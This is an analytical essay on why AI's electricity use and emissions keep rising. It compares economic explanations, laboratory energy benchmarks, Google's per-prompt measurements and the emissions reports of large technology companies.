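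The years from 2010 to 2018 are an even bigger problem. Data centres' electricity use barely rose, although the companies that owned them were competing for profit just as they are now. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, who are critics of the industry, concede in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) that efficiency alone was largely sufficient in the past. A constant pressure to expand can't by itself explain why electricity use was nearly flat in one decade and rose steeply in the next. An eco-Marxist could reply that companies had not yet found a use for computing that grew faster than efficiency improved. That may be true, but then much of the explanation for the rise is the new use, generative AI.

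Several of Li's figures are also unreliable. The note numbers are off by one. Even after correcting for that, one claim about the energy used to train GPT-4 cites a study of BLOOM, and another cites a 2021 paper, published two years before GPT-4 came out. Li also repeats a 2024 projection that data centres could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, which would have required consumption to double within a year. The claim that the compute for leading training runs doubled every 3.4 months covers only 2012 to 2018. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a doubling time of about 10 months for large models between 2015 and 2022.

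I would not reject the essay's argument over these numbers, but its thermodynamics has a deeper flaw.

Li measures the damage by entropy, roughly the dispersal of useful energy into waste heat. But most of the harm to people comes from the smoke and carbon dioxide released in generating the electricity, and training BLOOM caused far lower emissions than training OPT even though it produced more heat. Li writes, however, that the causes of the crisis are social and not thermodynamic, so the argument about accumulation can hold without the physics.

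Eco-Marxists may also be right for a political reason. A carbon charge could work well in theory but never become law, because the companies that would pay it have the money to block it. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe how AI companies shape regulation through advocacy and agenda-setting, and influence academic research by funding it. This political argument is separate from the claim that companies would keep expanding whatever the carbon price, so evidence for one doesn't support the other.

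Luccioni and colleagues take a middle position. They write that leading AI systems develop in an economy that rewards rapid growth and ever more computing, so developers make changes for the climate's sake only when these suit existing business incentives. Carbon taxes on data centres and limits on the scale of AI remain fringe proposals. Luccioni and colleagues want policies that penalise unsustainable practices, which is close to Pigou's remedy, but they go well beyond it by also calling for business models that don't depend on perpetual growth. They also caution that the Jevons paradox oversimplifies how efficiency, economic growth and people's behaviour affect one another.

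### Racing for position

Li's claim that no firm can limit its energy use without losing ground to rivals is about competition between firms and doesn't require a general theory of capitalism. Suppose two developers share a market worth $10 billion a year. They split it equally if they have the same amount of compute, but a developer with twice as much as its rival gets $8 billion. Doubling compute costs $2 billion.

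If neither doubles, each earns $5 billion. If only one does, it earns $6 billion after costs and its rival earns $2 billion. If both do, each earns $3 billion. Each developer earns more by doubling, whatever the other does, so both double. Their market shares stay the same, but each earns $2 billion less than if neither had doubled, and they use twice as much electricity.

A pollution charge might not change this. Doubling remains worthwhile in the example until it costs more than $3 billion, and a charge that raised computing costs by 3 to 5% would leave the cost well below that. Each developer's extra compute harms its rival as well as the people downwind, and a pollution charge doesn't cover the harm to the rival. An enforceable agreement to stay at the lower level would work better. However, the example leaves out users, who may get much better models because of the race.

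Companies are more tempted to race if one of them is likely to take most of the market. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that this is likely in AI because of increasing returns, meaning that a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. It also argues that the prospect of one company dominating helps explain why investors are putting in so much money.

Bhardwaj and colleagues include rivalry in a larger diagram of feedback loops. Six loops drive growth through forces including competitive pressure, hype, investment and the building of infrastructure. Only one loop holds growth back, because models have a limited ability to improve with scale. Environmental damage appears in the diagram as a result of growth but doesn't feed back into it, because no one holds the companies to account. A Pigouvian charge would create that feedback.

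The diagram shows what could drive growth but not how strongly each loop acts, because Bhardwaj and colleagues took the links from published literature and did not estimate their size. They wrote in January 2025 that the industry was running into diminishing returns and a shortage of training data. Models have since become much more capable, so those limits were evidently less restrictive than they seemed. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) quantifies a related idea by adding data-centre pollution to a computer model of global limits to growth, but its pollution figures are assumptions.

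People also compete when no profit is at stake. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) describes a norm among researchers that larger models are more valuable and interesting. A handful of benchmarks, or standard tests, define the state of the art, and awards, academic posts and funding go to people who beat them. Reviewers ask for large-scale experiments. Most university labs can't afford these, so they depend on companies for computing, and companies with a lot of it have good reason to preserve the norm.

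Varoquaux and colleagues' evidence that large models are often unnecessary comes largely from specialised tasks. One study found that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted seizures in epilepsy patients as well as deep learning did. In tasks such as outlining organs in medical images, performance also levels off as models get larger. This is good evidence that using a giant model for a narrow job is often a habit, but much weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which have improved greatly since 2024.

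States have their own reasons to compete over AI. Luccioni and colleagues warn that national efforts to control chip-making can lead countries to duplicate each other's factories and training infrastructure. A government seeking a strategic advantage doesn't need its AI to make money, so this rivalry could continue even if every data centre were publicly owned.

### How past prices shape today's technology

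Incentives also influence which chips and models people invent. In 1932 the economist John Hicks suggested that a change in relative prices encourages inventors to economise on whatever has become more expensive. Economists now study this as directed technical change. Because chips cost far more than the electricity they use, AI researchers have more reason to save chip time than to save power for its own sake.

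The Chinese company DeepSeek is a recent example. United States export controls limited its supply of advanced chips, which, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), may have forced its developers to find creative ways to get more out of weaker ones. Luccioni and colleagues agree that its model took relatively little energy and compute to train, mostly because of the export limits. But the model has nearly 700 billion parameters and writes long chains of reasoning, so it can take a lot of energy to run. DeepSeek had an incentive to save scarce computing power, but such savings need not always reduce the footprint.

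Early investment can also cause what economists call lock-in, where one design becomes so cheap that better alternatives never catch up. Varoquaux and colleagues trace today's combination of GPUs, large datasets and large neural networks to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. GPUs were originally made for video games, but AlexNet showed that a few of them could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Researchers then wrote their software for GPUs and manufacturers adapted the chips to AI, so each new project had more reason to use them. A rival design now has to outperform the GPU and also make up for more than a decade of work built around it.

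AlexNet brought a large efficiency gain, and later training runs grew to millions of GPU hours. More specialised chips could save energy again, but Luccioni and colleagues point out that they could also make buyers dependent on fewer suppliers.

Some of what seems inherent in today's methods may therefore result from which hardware was cheap in 2012. If chips that compute inside their memory had received as much investment as GPUs, AI might use much less electricity now. Those chips might also have failed, and there is no way to test this. Either way, a charge introduced today would change the power supply before it changed chip design.

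### Profit as a reason to save energy

The opposing view is that companies already have good reason to avoid waste, because electricity and chips cost money. One version, which Luccioni and colleagues describe but reject, is that there is no reason to single out AI over watching television or microwaving popcorn, since AI companies face the same energy prices as everyone else and will benefit from the same shift to renewables.

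Companies have a strong incentive to reduce compute per task. A method that halves compute saves half the electricity and frees half the chip's time, which is worth far more than the electricity. Varoquaux and colleagues themselves give examples of companies looking for savings. OpenAI advertised GPT-4o mini as cost-efficient, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed judging progress by tokens per dollar per watt. Booking.com found that beyond a certain point, a more accurate model brought it no more value. The steep fall in energy per AI task also fits with this incentive.

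Growth in total use may reflect what people want. If the price of a task halves and customers buy three times as many, each extra task was presumably worth at least its price to the buyer. The rebound effect would then be mostly beneficial, and the only problem would be damage not included in the price. This is Pigou's position with more emphasis on the value of what people buy.

The argument is less convincing when users don't pay for what they use. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024, according to Bhardwaj and colleagues, so investors were covering part of the cost. When a company adds AI to a product that people already use, there may be no purchase to show whether they value the addition.

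The incentive to cut costs also does little to clean up the power supply. A gas plant that gets a data centre running a year sooner may be the profitable choice, however much harm it does. Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026) quotes the aim of reducing the intensity of each unit of growth until growth becomes "increasingly decoupled" from its impact. If electricity use in AI-focused data centres keeps growing at its 2025 rate, emissions per kilowatt-hour will have to fall by a third every year just to keep their total emissions level.

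### What each explanation predicts

All of these explanations fit the two most commonly reported trends, falling energy per task and rising total use, so those trends do little to distinguish between them. Evidence from carbon charges and public developers is more informative. For example, a carbon charge shouldn't reduce computing much if the footprint is inherent or if a growth imperative drives it. But if the footprint is inherent, a public laboratory should need as much energy as a company for the same work, while a growth imperative implies that a laboratory with no need for profit would expand less than a company.

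The table lists the predictions that each explanation implies. The explanations' supporters don't always state these predictions, and some might dispute them.

| Explanation | Energy per task | Total use | Response to a carbon charge | Public or state developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent in today's methods | Falls only as fast as chips and methods improve | Grows with the number and difficulty of tasks | Cleaner power, but less computing only if people go without | Same energy as companies for the same task |
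| Unpaid damage | Slightly too high, since electricity is a small part of the cost | Somewhat too high | Substantially cleaner power and slightly less computing | No better than companies unless they take the damage into account |
| Growth imperative | Falls, because savings raise profits | Keeps rising as companies reinvest | Little lasting effect on expansion | Less expansion if they don't need profits |
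| Rivalry | Higher than the task needs, because developers fear falling behind | Rises until the race ends or the money runs out | Small unless the charge is large compared with the prize | As much expansion as companies if they are in the race, less if they are not |
| Benefits to users | Falls, because waste costs money | Rises as long as extra use is worth its price | The least valuable uses disappear first | Similar to companies if they serve the same users |

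## Laboratory measurements: the same task on different models

Scaling laws estimate how much compute a better model takes, not how much electricity a particular task uses on a real machine. Researchers can measure the electricity directly by running the same requests on the same hardware, changing only the model or one setting, and reading the electricity use from sensors built into the chips. Any difference between two readings then comes from the model or the setting, not from the data center or its customers.

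### How AI Energy Score tests a model

AI Energy Score runs tests like this for ten common tasks, including writing text, generating images and transcribing speech. Its leader, Sasha Luccioni, works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models. Each task has a fixed set of 1,000 requests, which the project sampled equally from three existing datasets. The model runs on Nvidia H100 chips, handles one request at a time and goes through the whole set ten times. Its score is the average number of watt-hours the chips used per 1,000 requests.

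The score covers only the chips, so it understates the electricity a data centre would use for the same work. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts AI chips' share of a data centre's electricity at 50 to 70%, so the full amount would be roughly 1.4 to 2 times the score.

In the project's latest results, from December 2025, energy use for the same task varied widely between models. A small model trained only to label text as positive or negative used 0.22 Wh per 1,000 requests, while T5-11B, a general text model with 11 billion parameters, used 28 Wh for the same task. The highest and lowest results differed by a factor of about 3,200 for finding the answer to a question in a given passage, and by a factor of nine for generating images. Chung's group at the University of Michigan found differences of up to 300 times on some tasks, according to Michigan Engineering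 (2026).

These scores measure electricity use, not quality. AI Energy Score encourages users to look at accuracy as well, which matters because the model that uses the least electricity may be useless. DistilGPT2 has the lowest score for writing text, but it is a cut-down version of a 2019 model and can't reliably follow instructions.

### From 0.05 to 50 watt-hours per task

Spencer and colleagues used the project's results for the IEA's 2026 comparison of text tasks. Their figures cover chip electricity only.

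| Label in the IEA's figure | Model | Wh per task | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, medium language model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning off | 0.05 | Measured |
| Text generation, large mixture-of-experts model | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.31 | Measured |
| Text generation, reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning on | 7.6 | Measured |
| Agentic | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning off | 1.14 | Estimated |
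| Agentic with reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning on | 50 | Estimated |

The highest energy figure is 1,000 times the lowest, but both are for the same 70-billion-parameter model. Turning on reasoning multiplied its energy use by about 150, and using it as an agent multiplied that by another six or seven. Spencer and colleagues calculated the agent figures for jobs of four to six model calls and caution that these figures show only the order of magnitude.

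The 0.05 Wh figure probably describes a reply of only a few words. The testers fixed text replies at ten tokens in trial runs from October 2024, according to Hugging Face's logs. They may have changed the length later, but the energy needed to read the chip's memory suggests a similar one. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) cites about 93 picojoules for reading one byte on a chip of the H100's generation. That comes to about 13 joules per token when a model of this size serves one user. At that rate, 0.05 Wh, or 180 joules, is enough for about 14 tokens.

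Results for older models of the same size add to the doubt. Meta's Llama-3-70B used about 1.7 Wh per reply, 34 times as much as the DeepSeek model without reasoning, although the DeepSeek model is an adapted Llama model and needs about as much calculation per token. Differences in reply length or test software might explain the gap. According to the documentation for *AI Energy Benchmarks*, a testing package on PyPI that can use the project's prompts, results from its two modes aren't directly comparable. If the baseline were 1.7 Wh, reasoning would raise energy use by a factor of four or five, not 150. The Qwen figure is also unclear, because the project lists almost the same value for that model, 0.30 Wh, under reasoning.

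A factor of 20 to 30 seems a better general estimate for reasoning. Fortune (2025) reports that reasoning raised energy use by a factor of 30 on average in AI Energy Score's tests. Chung and colleagues found a factor of 23 for Qwen 3 32B, which used 0.026 Wh for an average chat reply and 0.61 Wh for an average problem that it reasoned through. The problems took 11 times as many tokens, and each token took about twice as much energy because long chains of reasoning fill the chip's memory, so it can serve fewer users at once. The problems were presumably harder than the chat requests, so turning reasoning on probably doesn't account for the whole increase.

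Chung and colleagues' chat replies averaged 627 tokens, yet each used about half as much energy as the IEA's very short reply. Their model was smaller and their chip newer, but the main reason is probably that their server handled up to 512 requests at once. Their tests follow *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) in imitating a commercial service, whereas AI Energy Score runs one request at a time to keep the comparison fair. *Energy Use of AI Inference*, a study by Microsoft researchers, estimates that figures from outside production conditions can overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. AI Energy Score is therefore useful for ranking models but a poor guide to how much energy a large service uses. Companies' own figures per prompt, covered in the next section, are better evidence for that.

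The energy used to generate images and video depends even less on model size. In Chung and colleagues' tests, each video took between 7 and 320 Wh to generate. Hunyuan-DiT, an image model with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion. The smaller model refined each image in 50 steps, compared with 28 for the larger one. Users can often change the number of steps or the resolution, so part of the energy use depends on default settings.

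### What saves energy, and what it costs

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Chung and colleagues compared a Qwen 3 model that has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion per token with an ordinary Qwen 3 model that uses all of its 32 billion. The mixture-of-experts model used 3.56 times less energy per token. That figure overstates the saving if the model needs more tokens to solve a problem or makes more mistakes. The chips must also hold every expert in memory, including the idle ones. A larger version, with 235 billion parameters and 22 billion in use, needed several chips and used more energy per token than the ordinary 32-billion model.

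Engineers can also store a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed but can make answers slightly worse. Whether this saves energy depends on how many requests run together. With 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit versions used more electricity in all seven of Chung and colleagues' comparisons, typically 30% more, because converting between formats takes extra work. With 65 to 256 requests, they used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, typically 11% less.

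Batching means running many requests together so that they share each reading of the model's parameters. Chung and colleagues found that it can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five without changing the model, but it also slows each user's output. When Ma and colleagues went from 1 request to 32, the wait between a user's tokens grew by 9 to 34% on ordinary models. On mixture-of-experts models it grew 2.5 to 4 times, since different requests need different experts and the chip has to read them all.

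*Understanding Efficiency* (2026) measured several of these changes together. Energy per request fell from 0.12 Wh to 0.0011 Wh, a factor of about 110, when the testers switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, used serving software that groups requests, and spaced the requests regularly. The starting point was very wasteful, so a commercial service that already uses most of these methods could not save nearly as much.

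Speculative decoding is one of the few methods that can save energy and make replies faster. A program that needs little computation, often a small model, guesses the next few tokens. The main model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. It can therefore produce several tokens each time it reads its parameters, and since it checks every token, quality shouldn't suffer. Ma and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the best guessing method for each saved a median of 54% of the energy for generating text when serving one user. Replies also came 1.3 to 4.3 times faster.

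The saving from speculative decoding shrinks as batches grow, because batching and speculative decoding both save energy by sharing memory reads. For Qwen3-14B, the saving fell from 54% with one request to 18% with 64. At large batch sizes, a guessing method that is often wrong can raise energy use, since the main model has to check the bad guesses too. Ma and colleagues ran their main batch tests on programming requests. Guesses succeed less often in ordinary conversation, so a chatbot would probably save less. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) reports two methods that made Vicuna-13B faster but increased its energy use.

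Caching stores the results of earlier work, such as processing the instructions that begin every request, so that the chip doesn't have to repeat it. Spencer and colleagues list caching among the methods that can substantially reduce energy use but don't give a figure. The saving is probably small when a short question gets a long answer, because most of the energy goes into generating the answer. It should be larger when many people ask about the same long document. A cache also takes up memory that could hold more requests, and if a service stores complete answers, users may get an outdated one.

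Shortening a reasoning model's reasoning is an obvious way to save electricity. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. In AI Energy Score's results, the 20-billion-parameter model used 79% less electricity on the low setting than on the high one, and the 120-billion-parameter model used 38% less. The low setting is likely to produce more mistakes on hard problems. A smaller model can use more electricity than a larger one if its reasoning isn't limited. SmolLM3-3B, with 3 billion parameters, used 12.8 Wh per request with reasoning on, compared with 7.6 Wh for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

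*Toward Sustainable Distributed LLM Inference* (2026) concludes from such measurements that energy per query isn't fixed for a given model, and that operators should choose settings according to the length of each request and how busy the system is. So even with today's methods, no task has a single inherent energy figure. Operators already want to free up expensive chips, so the savings they are most likely to leave unused are those that customers can notice, such as using a smaller model or less reasoning.

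### A right-sizing example

Right-sizing means using the smallest model that does a task well enough. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. According to AI Energy Score, the large gpt-oss model uses 8.5 Wh per request at its high reasoning setting, and the small one uses 1.14 Wh at its low setting.

All requests to the large model: 1,000 × 8.5 = 8,500 Wh

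Easy requests to the small model: 800 × 1.14 + 200 × 8.5 ≈ 2,610 Wh

The service saves 69% of its chip electricity by handling easy requests with the small model on low reasoning. Using the small model with high reasoning for those requests would save only 28%, and using the large model with low reasoning would save 30%. Most of the saving therefore depends on making both changes.

Requests must first be sorted into easy and hard ones. A classifier like those AI Energy Score tests for telling positive text from negative would add only about 0.0002 Wh per request, though sorting questions by difficulty is a harder task.

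The small model may also get some easy requests wrong, and users may then ask again. If 10% of the 800 easy requests fail and the large model has to redo them, the total rises to about 3,290 Wh and the saving falls to 61%. The small model would have to fail on about 87% of easy requests before the repeats cancelled the saving. Repeated questions are therefore a weak energy argument against right-sizing, at least when the small model uses so much less energy.

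Running two models could also reduce the saving because each would receive fewer requests, and so run smaller batches, and the operator would need enough chips to hold both. This hardly matters to a service with millions of users, but a small company might lose much of the saving.

The 69% also leaves out any rebound effect, which a laboratory test with a fixed set of prompts can't detect.

### Do companies use more capability than tasks need?

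Laboratory tests support part of Spencer and colleagues' claim that competition and users' expectations lead companies to deploy more capability than tasks need. The energy used for the same task can vary between models by a factor of tens or hundreds, so using a larger model than necessary could waste a lot of electricity. Spencer and colleagues add that small specialised models increasingly match older, larger general models on narrow tasks. But customers are likely to compare a small model with the best one available now.

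There is much less evidence that companies do use larger models than their tasks need, or that competition is the reason, and Spencer and colleagues cite none. People from Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face reviewed drafts of their study, so some people who know what companies deploy could have objected, but that is weak support for a single passage. Testing the claim would require a record of real requests, the model the company used for each, and an assessment of how well a smaller model would have answered.

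Companies could reply that customers pay for reliability on hard cases and often can't tell in advance which requests will be hard. Suppose the large model gets 1 request in 100 wrong and the small one gets 5 wrong, and each mistake takes an employee ten minutes to fix, which costs $5. The small model's extra mistakes then cost $20 per 100 requests. On the gpt-oss figures, using it for those requests saves 0.74 kilowatt-hours, worth about 6 cents at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if chip time costs ten times as much as the electricity, the total saving is less than a dollar. A mistake that nobody notices could cost far more than $5.

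For a customer like this, the large model isn't wasteful, and a charge for environmental damage wouldn't change the choice. The argument is weaker for requests that both models answer equally well, such as alphabetizing a list. It is weaker still for AI features that users neither asked for nor pay for.

Measuring a chip's electricity use doesn't show whether a company chose a large model to keep up with a rival or because its customers can't tolerate mistakes. A company could come closer to finding out by sending a random half of its easy requests to a smaller model, without telling users which model had answered, and recording how often they repeated the question, complained or left. If users behaved the same with both models, the larger model's extra electricity would have brought them little benefit.

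## What companies' records of deployed systems show

Only the company that runs an AI service knows how busy its machines are and which model answers each question. Google published measurements of its own service in August 2025. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, by Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, reports that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, one thirty-third of what it used a year earlier. Google's total electricity use grew quickly over the same period.

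### What Google counted

Elsworth and colleagues listed every model that helps answer Gemini prompts, including the small ones that sort and route the prompts. They measured the electricity going into the machines that run those models and divided it by the number of prompts, which gave 0.24 Wh per prompt. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads used another 0.02 Wh. The figure leaves out training, users' own devices and the internet connection between them and Google.

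If Google had counted only the AI chips in its most efficient data centres, the figure would have been 0.10 Wh. Differences in what is counted help explain why published figures vary so much. Elsworth and colleagues point out that two laboratory benchmarks of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave about 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt, a sixfold difference.

The carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt depends heavily on how emissions are counted. It uses market-based emissions of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which give Google credit for the clean energy it buys. The grids that supply its data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, which would roughly triple the figure to about 0.09 grams. The water figure of 0.26 millilitres covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power plants use.

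### What drove the fall

Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Multiplied together, these account for nearly all of the 33-fold fall. The model improvements include mixture-of-experts designs, numbers with fewer bits, speculative decoding and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). Elsworth and colleagues don't say how much each of these contributed.

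The breakdown would be useful because these methods save energy in different ways. Speculative decoding gives the same answer with less electricity. Right-sizing, which here means moving prompts from a large model to a small distilled one, may make the answers better or worse. Either way, Google cut the energy of a typical prompt while competing hard for users, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that competition makes companies answer everything with their largest model.

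However, a 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies a starting point of about 8 Wh in May 2024, well over twice an outside estimate of 3 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023. Some of the improvement may have come from fixing an unusually wasteful service.

Carbon per prompt fell by a factor of 44, more than energy did, mainly because Google's market-based emissions per kilowatt-hour fell from 135 to 94 grams. The grids' own emissions per kilowatt-hour fell much less, from 366 to 345 grams. Calculated with the grid figures, electricity emissions per prompt would have fallen about 35-fold instead of the 47-fold that Google reports.

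### What a median leaves out

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is the average for one model, not the median of individually measured prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and found which model answered the middle prompt in that order.

A median of this kind can change sharply when traffic moves between models. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and answers 49% of prompts, while a large one uses 2 Wh and answers 51%. The median is 2 Wh. If the company moves 2% of all prompts from the large model to the small one, the median drops by 90%, to 0.2 Wh, but the average falls by only 3%, from 1.12 to 1.08 Wh. The study doesn't show that Google's figure fell for this reason, but the published numbers aren't enough to rule out that this explains part of the drop.

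Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts, those with very long outputs or sent to little-used models, use disproportionate energy and would skew an average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would understate Gemini's total, perhaps by a lot, because the heavy prompts also use electricity. The figure also excludes image and video generation and AI features in Google's other products.

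Google was still citing the same comparison on its sustainability website in 2026, with a warning that energy per prompt changes as models and users' habits change. Reasoning and agents, which use far more energy per request, have become much more common since May 2025.

In a June 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt, which isn't directly comparable with Google's median. If the average includes all prompts, even the heavy ones, it may be the more impressive figure. Altman didn't explain what it covered or how OpenAI measured it, so there is no way to tell.

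The French company Mistral AI published a lifecycle assessment of its Large 2 model in July 2025. Elsworth and colleagues report that a 400-token reply caused 1.14 grams of emissions and consumed 45 millilitres of water, about 35 times Google's carbon figure and 170 times its water figure. Lifecycle assessments normally include stages that Google left out, so this gap doesn't show that Mistral's service is 35 times as wasteful.

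### Where the planned capacity is going

Even on the IEA's generous estimate of 10 billion prompts a day at 1 Wh each, chatbots use less than 1% of data centres' electricity.

The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use about 310 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. At 1 Wh per prompt, that increase would power an extra 850 billion prompts a day, or about 100 for every person on Earth, which is more than anyone expects people to type. At 50 Wh per job, the IEA's rough figure for an agent that reasons, it would power 17 billion jobs a day. That is 170 for each of 100 million office workers, which is high but conceivable if agents work in teams.

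Companies are therefore building mainly for uses other than short text chats. Readers can learn almost nothing about these other uses from energy per chatbot prompt, the number that companies publish most readily. Much of the capacity is also for expected future demand, since companies have to order chips and power years before they know what customers will want.

### Company totals

Google's data centres used 14.4 TWh in 2020 and 30.8 TWh in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*. Consumption rose 27% in 2024 alone, even though Google was getting more than six times as much computing from each unit of electricity as five years earlier. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that the data centres used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of almost 39%.

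Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) puts the company's electricity use in 2025 at about 3.5 times its 2019 level, after it rose 37% that year, so the 2024 figure was about 2.6 times the 2019 level. If each unit of electricity did six times as much computing in 2024 as in 2019, Google did roughly 15 times as much computing. Without the efficiency gain, that computing would have needed six times the electricity, though Google would hardly have paid for that much.

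Microsoft's electricity use more than tripled in five years, from 10.8 TWh in its 2020 financial year to 37.0 TWh in the year to June 2025, with a 24% increase in the last year alone, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Amazon reports that its newest AI training chip, Trainium3, produces over five times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor. Amazon's total emissions still rose by 16% in 2025, to 80.9 million tonnes, although that total includes delivery vans and shops as well as data centres.

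| Change in the latest year | Google (2025) | Microsoft (year to June 2025) | Amazon (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from purchased electricity, market-based | −3% | +945% | +34% |
| Emissions from supplies and equipment | +25% (whole supply chain) | +44% (capital goods) | +43% (capital goods) |
| Total emissions | +18% | +27% | +16% |

The first row mostly reflects accounting. Google's electricity use grew faster than Microsoft's, yet its reported electricity emissions fell while Microsoft's rose more than tenfold. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) attributes much of Microsoft's jump to a decision to stop relying on renewable energy certificates from existing projects, which don't necessarily lead to new clean power. Microsoft's location-based emissions, which exclude the effect of such purchases, rose only 21%, from 10.0 to 12.0 million tonnes.

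Even after the change, the two methods can give very different results. For North America, Microsoft lists electricity emissions of 6.3 million tonnes under the location-based method and 1,232 tonnes under the market-based method. Microsoft says in *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy. The fact sheet shows purchases and on-site generation covering 34.5 of the 37.0 TWh, and Microsoft appears to reach 100% by also counting renewable power already in the grid.

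Emissions from equipment are harder to reduce on paper. Capital goods, which include data centres and servers, account for almost half of Amazon's increase in emissions, but hardware causes less than a third of a prompt's emissions in the Gemini study. Part of the difference arises because Elsworth and colleagues spread a chip's manufacturing emissions over its working life, while companies' annual reports count them all in the year of purchase. A company that is expanding quickly therefore reports the emissions from making its hardware before that hardware does most of its computing. Amazon's emissions should rise more slowly when it builds less, but *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the company's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, expects the data-centre buildout to keep increasing its footprint for years.

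### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

In 2022 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that efficient models, specialised chips, well-run data centres and clean electricity could cut the emissions of a training run enormously. They also argued that total training emissions would fall if the whole field adopted these practices.

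In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), Morand, Névéol and Ligozat estimated the electricity use, carbon emissions and metal depletion caused by training AI models, including the impact of making the hardware. Of the 897 notable models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, 234 had enough information to assess. Developers had published the number of chips and the training time for 131 of these. For the other 103, the researchers estimated chip time by dividing the total number of operations by about 27% of the chip's top speed, the share they assumed chips reach in practice.

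All three rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Chips became far more efficient over those years, but developers used many more of them for each model. Emissions still rose when Morand and colleagues recalculated the footprints as if the carbon intensity of electricity had fallen by 25% a year from 2019, which would have made it more than 80% cleaner by 2025.

The estimates for single models are rough. Morand and colleagues put GPT-4's training at 32.8 gigawatt-hours and 15,000 tonnes of emissions, while Rottenberg and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.2 gigawatt-hours and about 3,100 tonnes. For BLOOM, Morand and colleagues' method gives 220 tonnes, compared with published figures of 50 to 80. The method's estimate is too high because it is based on the wrong location and electricity supply. Errors of this size matter little to the overall trend, because energy use grew by several orders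 of magnitude.

Morand and colleagues' explanation of the trend is weaker than their evidence for it. They find that models trained on more efficient chips used more energy and say this is consistent with a rebound effect. But efficiency and model size both rose over time, so they would be correlated even if neither had caused the other. They also judge software efficiency by the number of operations per parameter, which depends mostly on how much text a model trains on. Developers have deliberately trained small models on more text because it makes them cheaper to run, so a rise in this number can indicate efficiency.

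The forecast has done poorly so far. Patterson and colleagues made it conditional on everyone adopting best practices, and it covered the field's total emissions, whereas Morand and colleagues studied individual notable models. But the leading developers adopted most of those practices and used them to train much larger models. The forecast was based on the energy needed for a fixed amount of training, so it couldn't account for how much training developers would choose to do.

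### Five tests for a company's claim

*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about sustainable AI wrongly present a real, measured improvement in one part of the system as evidence that the whole system is becoming sustainable. It proposes five tests for such claims.

In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer reports that the company's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025 while its electricity demand rose by 37% (Brandt, 2026). Brandt concludes that it is "possible to decouple our rapid operational growth from our carbon footprint".

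| Test | Question | Google's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Did the total fall, or only the amount per unit? | Passes. Operational emissions are a total, and they fell slightly. |
| Boundary | Does the claim cover the whole system? | Fails. Supply-chain emissions rose by 25%. |
| Reinvestment | Did efficiency gains reduce total use? | Fails. Electricity demand rose by 37%. |
| Burden shifting | Did the harm shrink or move elsewhere? | Fails at least partly. Emissions fell in operations and rose in manufacturing. |
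| Governance | Does anything binding limit the total? | Fails. Google calls its climate goals "intentionally aspirational". |

The boundary failure weakens Brandt's claim most, because Google's total emissions rose by 18%. Brandt reports the supply-chain increase later in the same post. Gujral and colleagues say that claims failing the last two tests "begin to function as greenwashing" if companies present them as sustainability, whatever the motive. That seems harsh here, since Brandt also says climate goals are getting harder to reach, but the decoupling claim goes further than the figures support.

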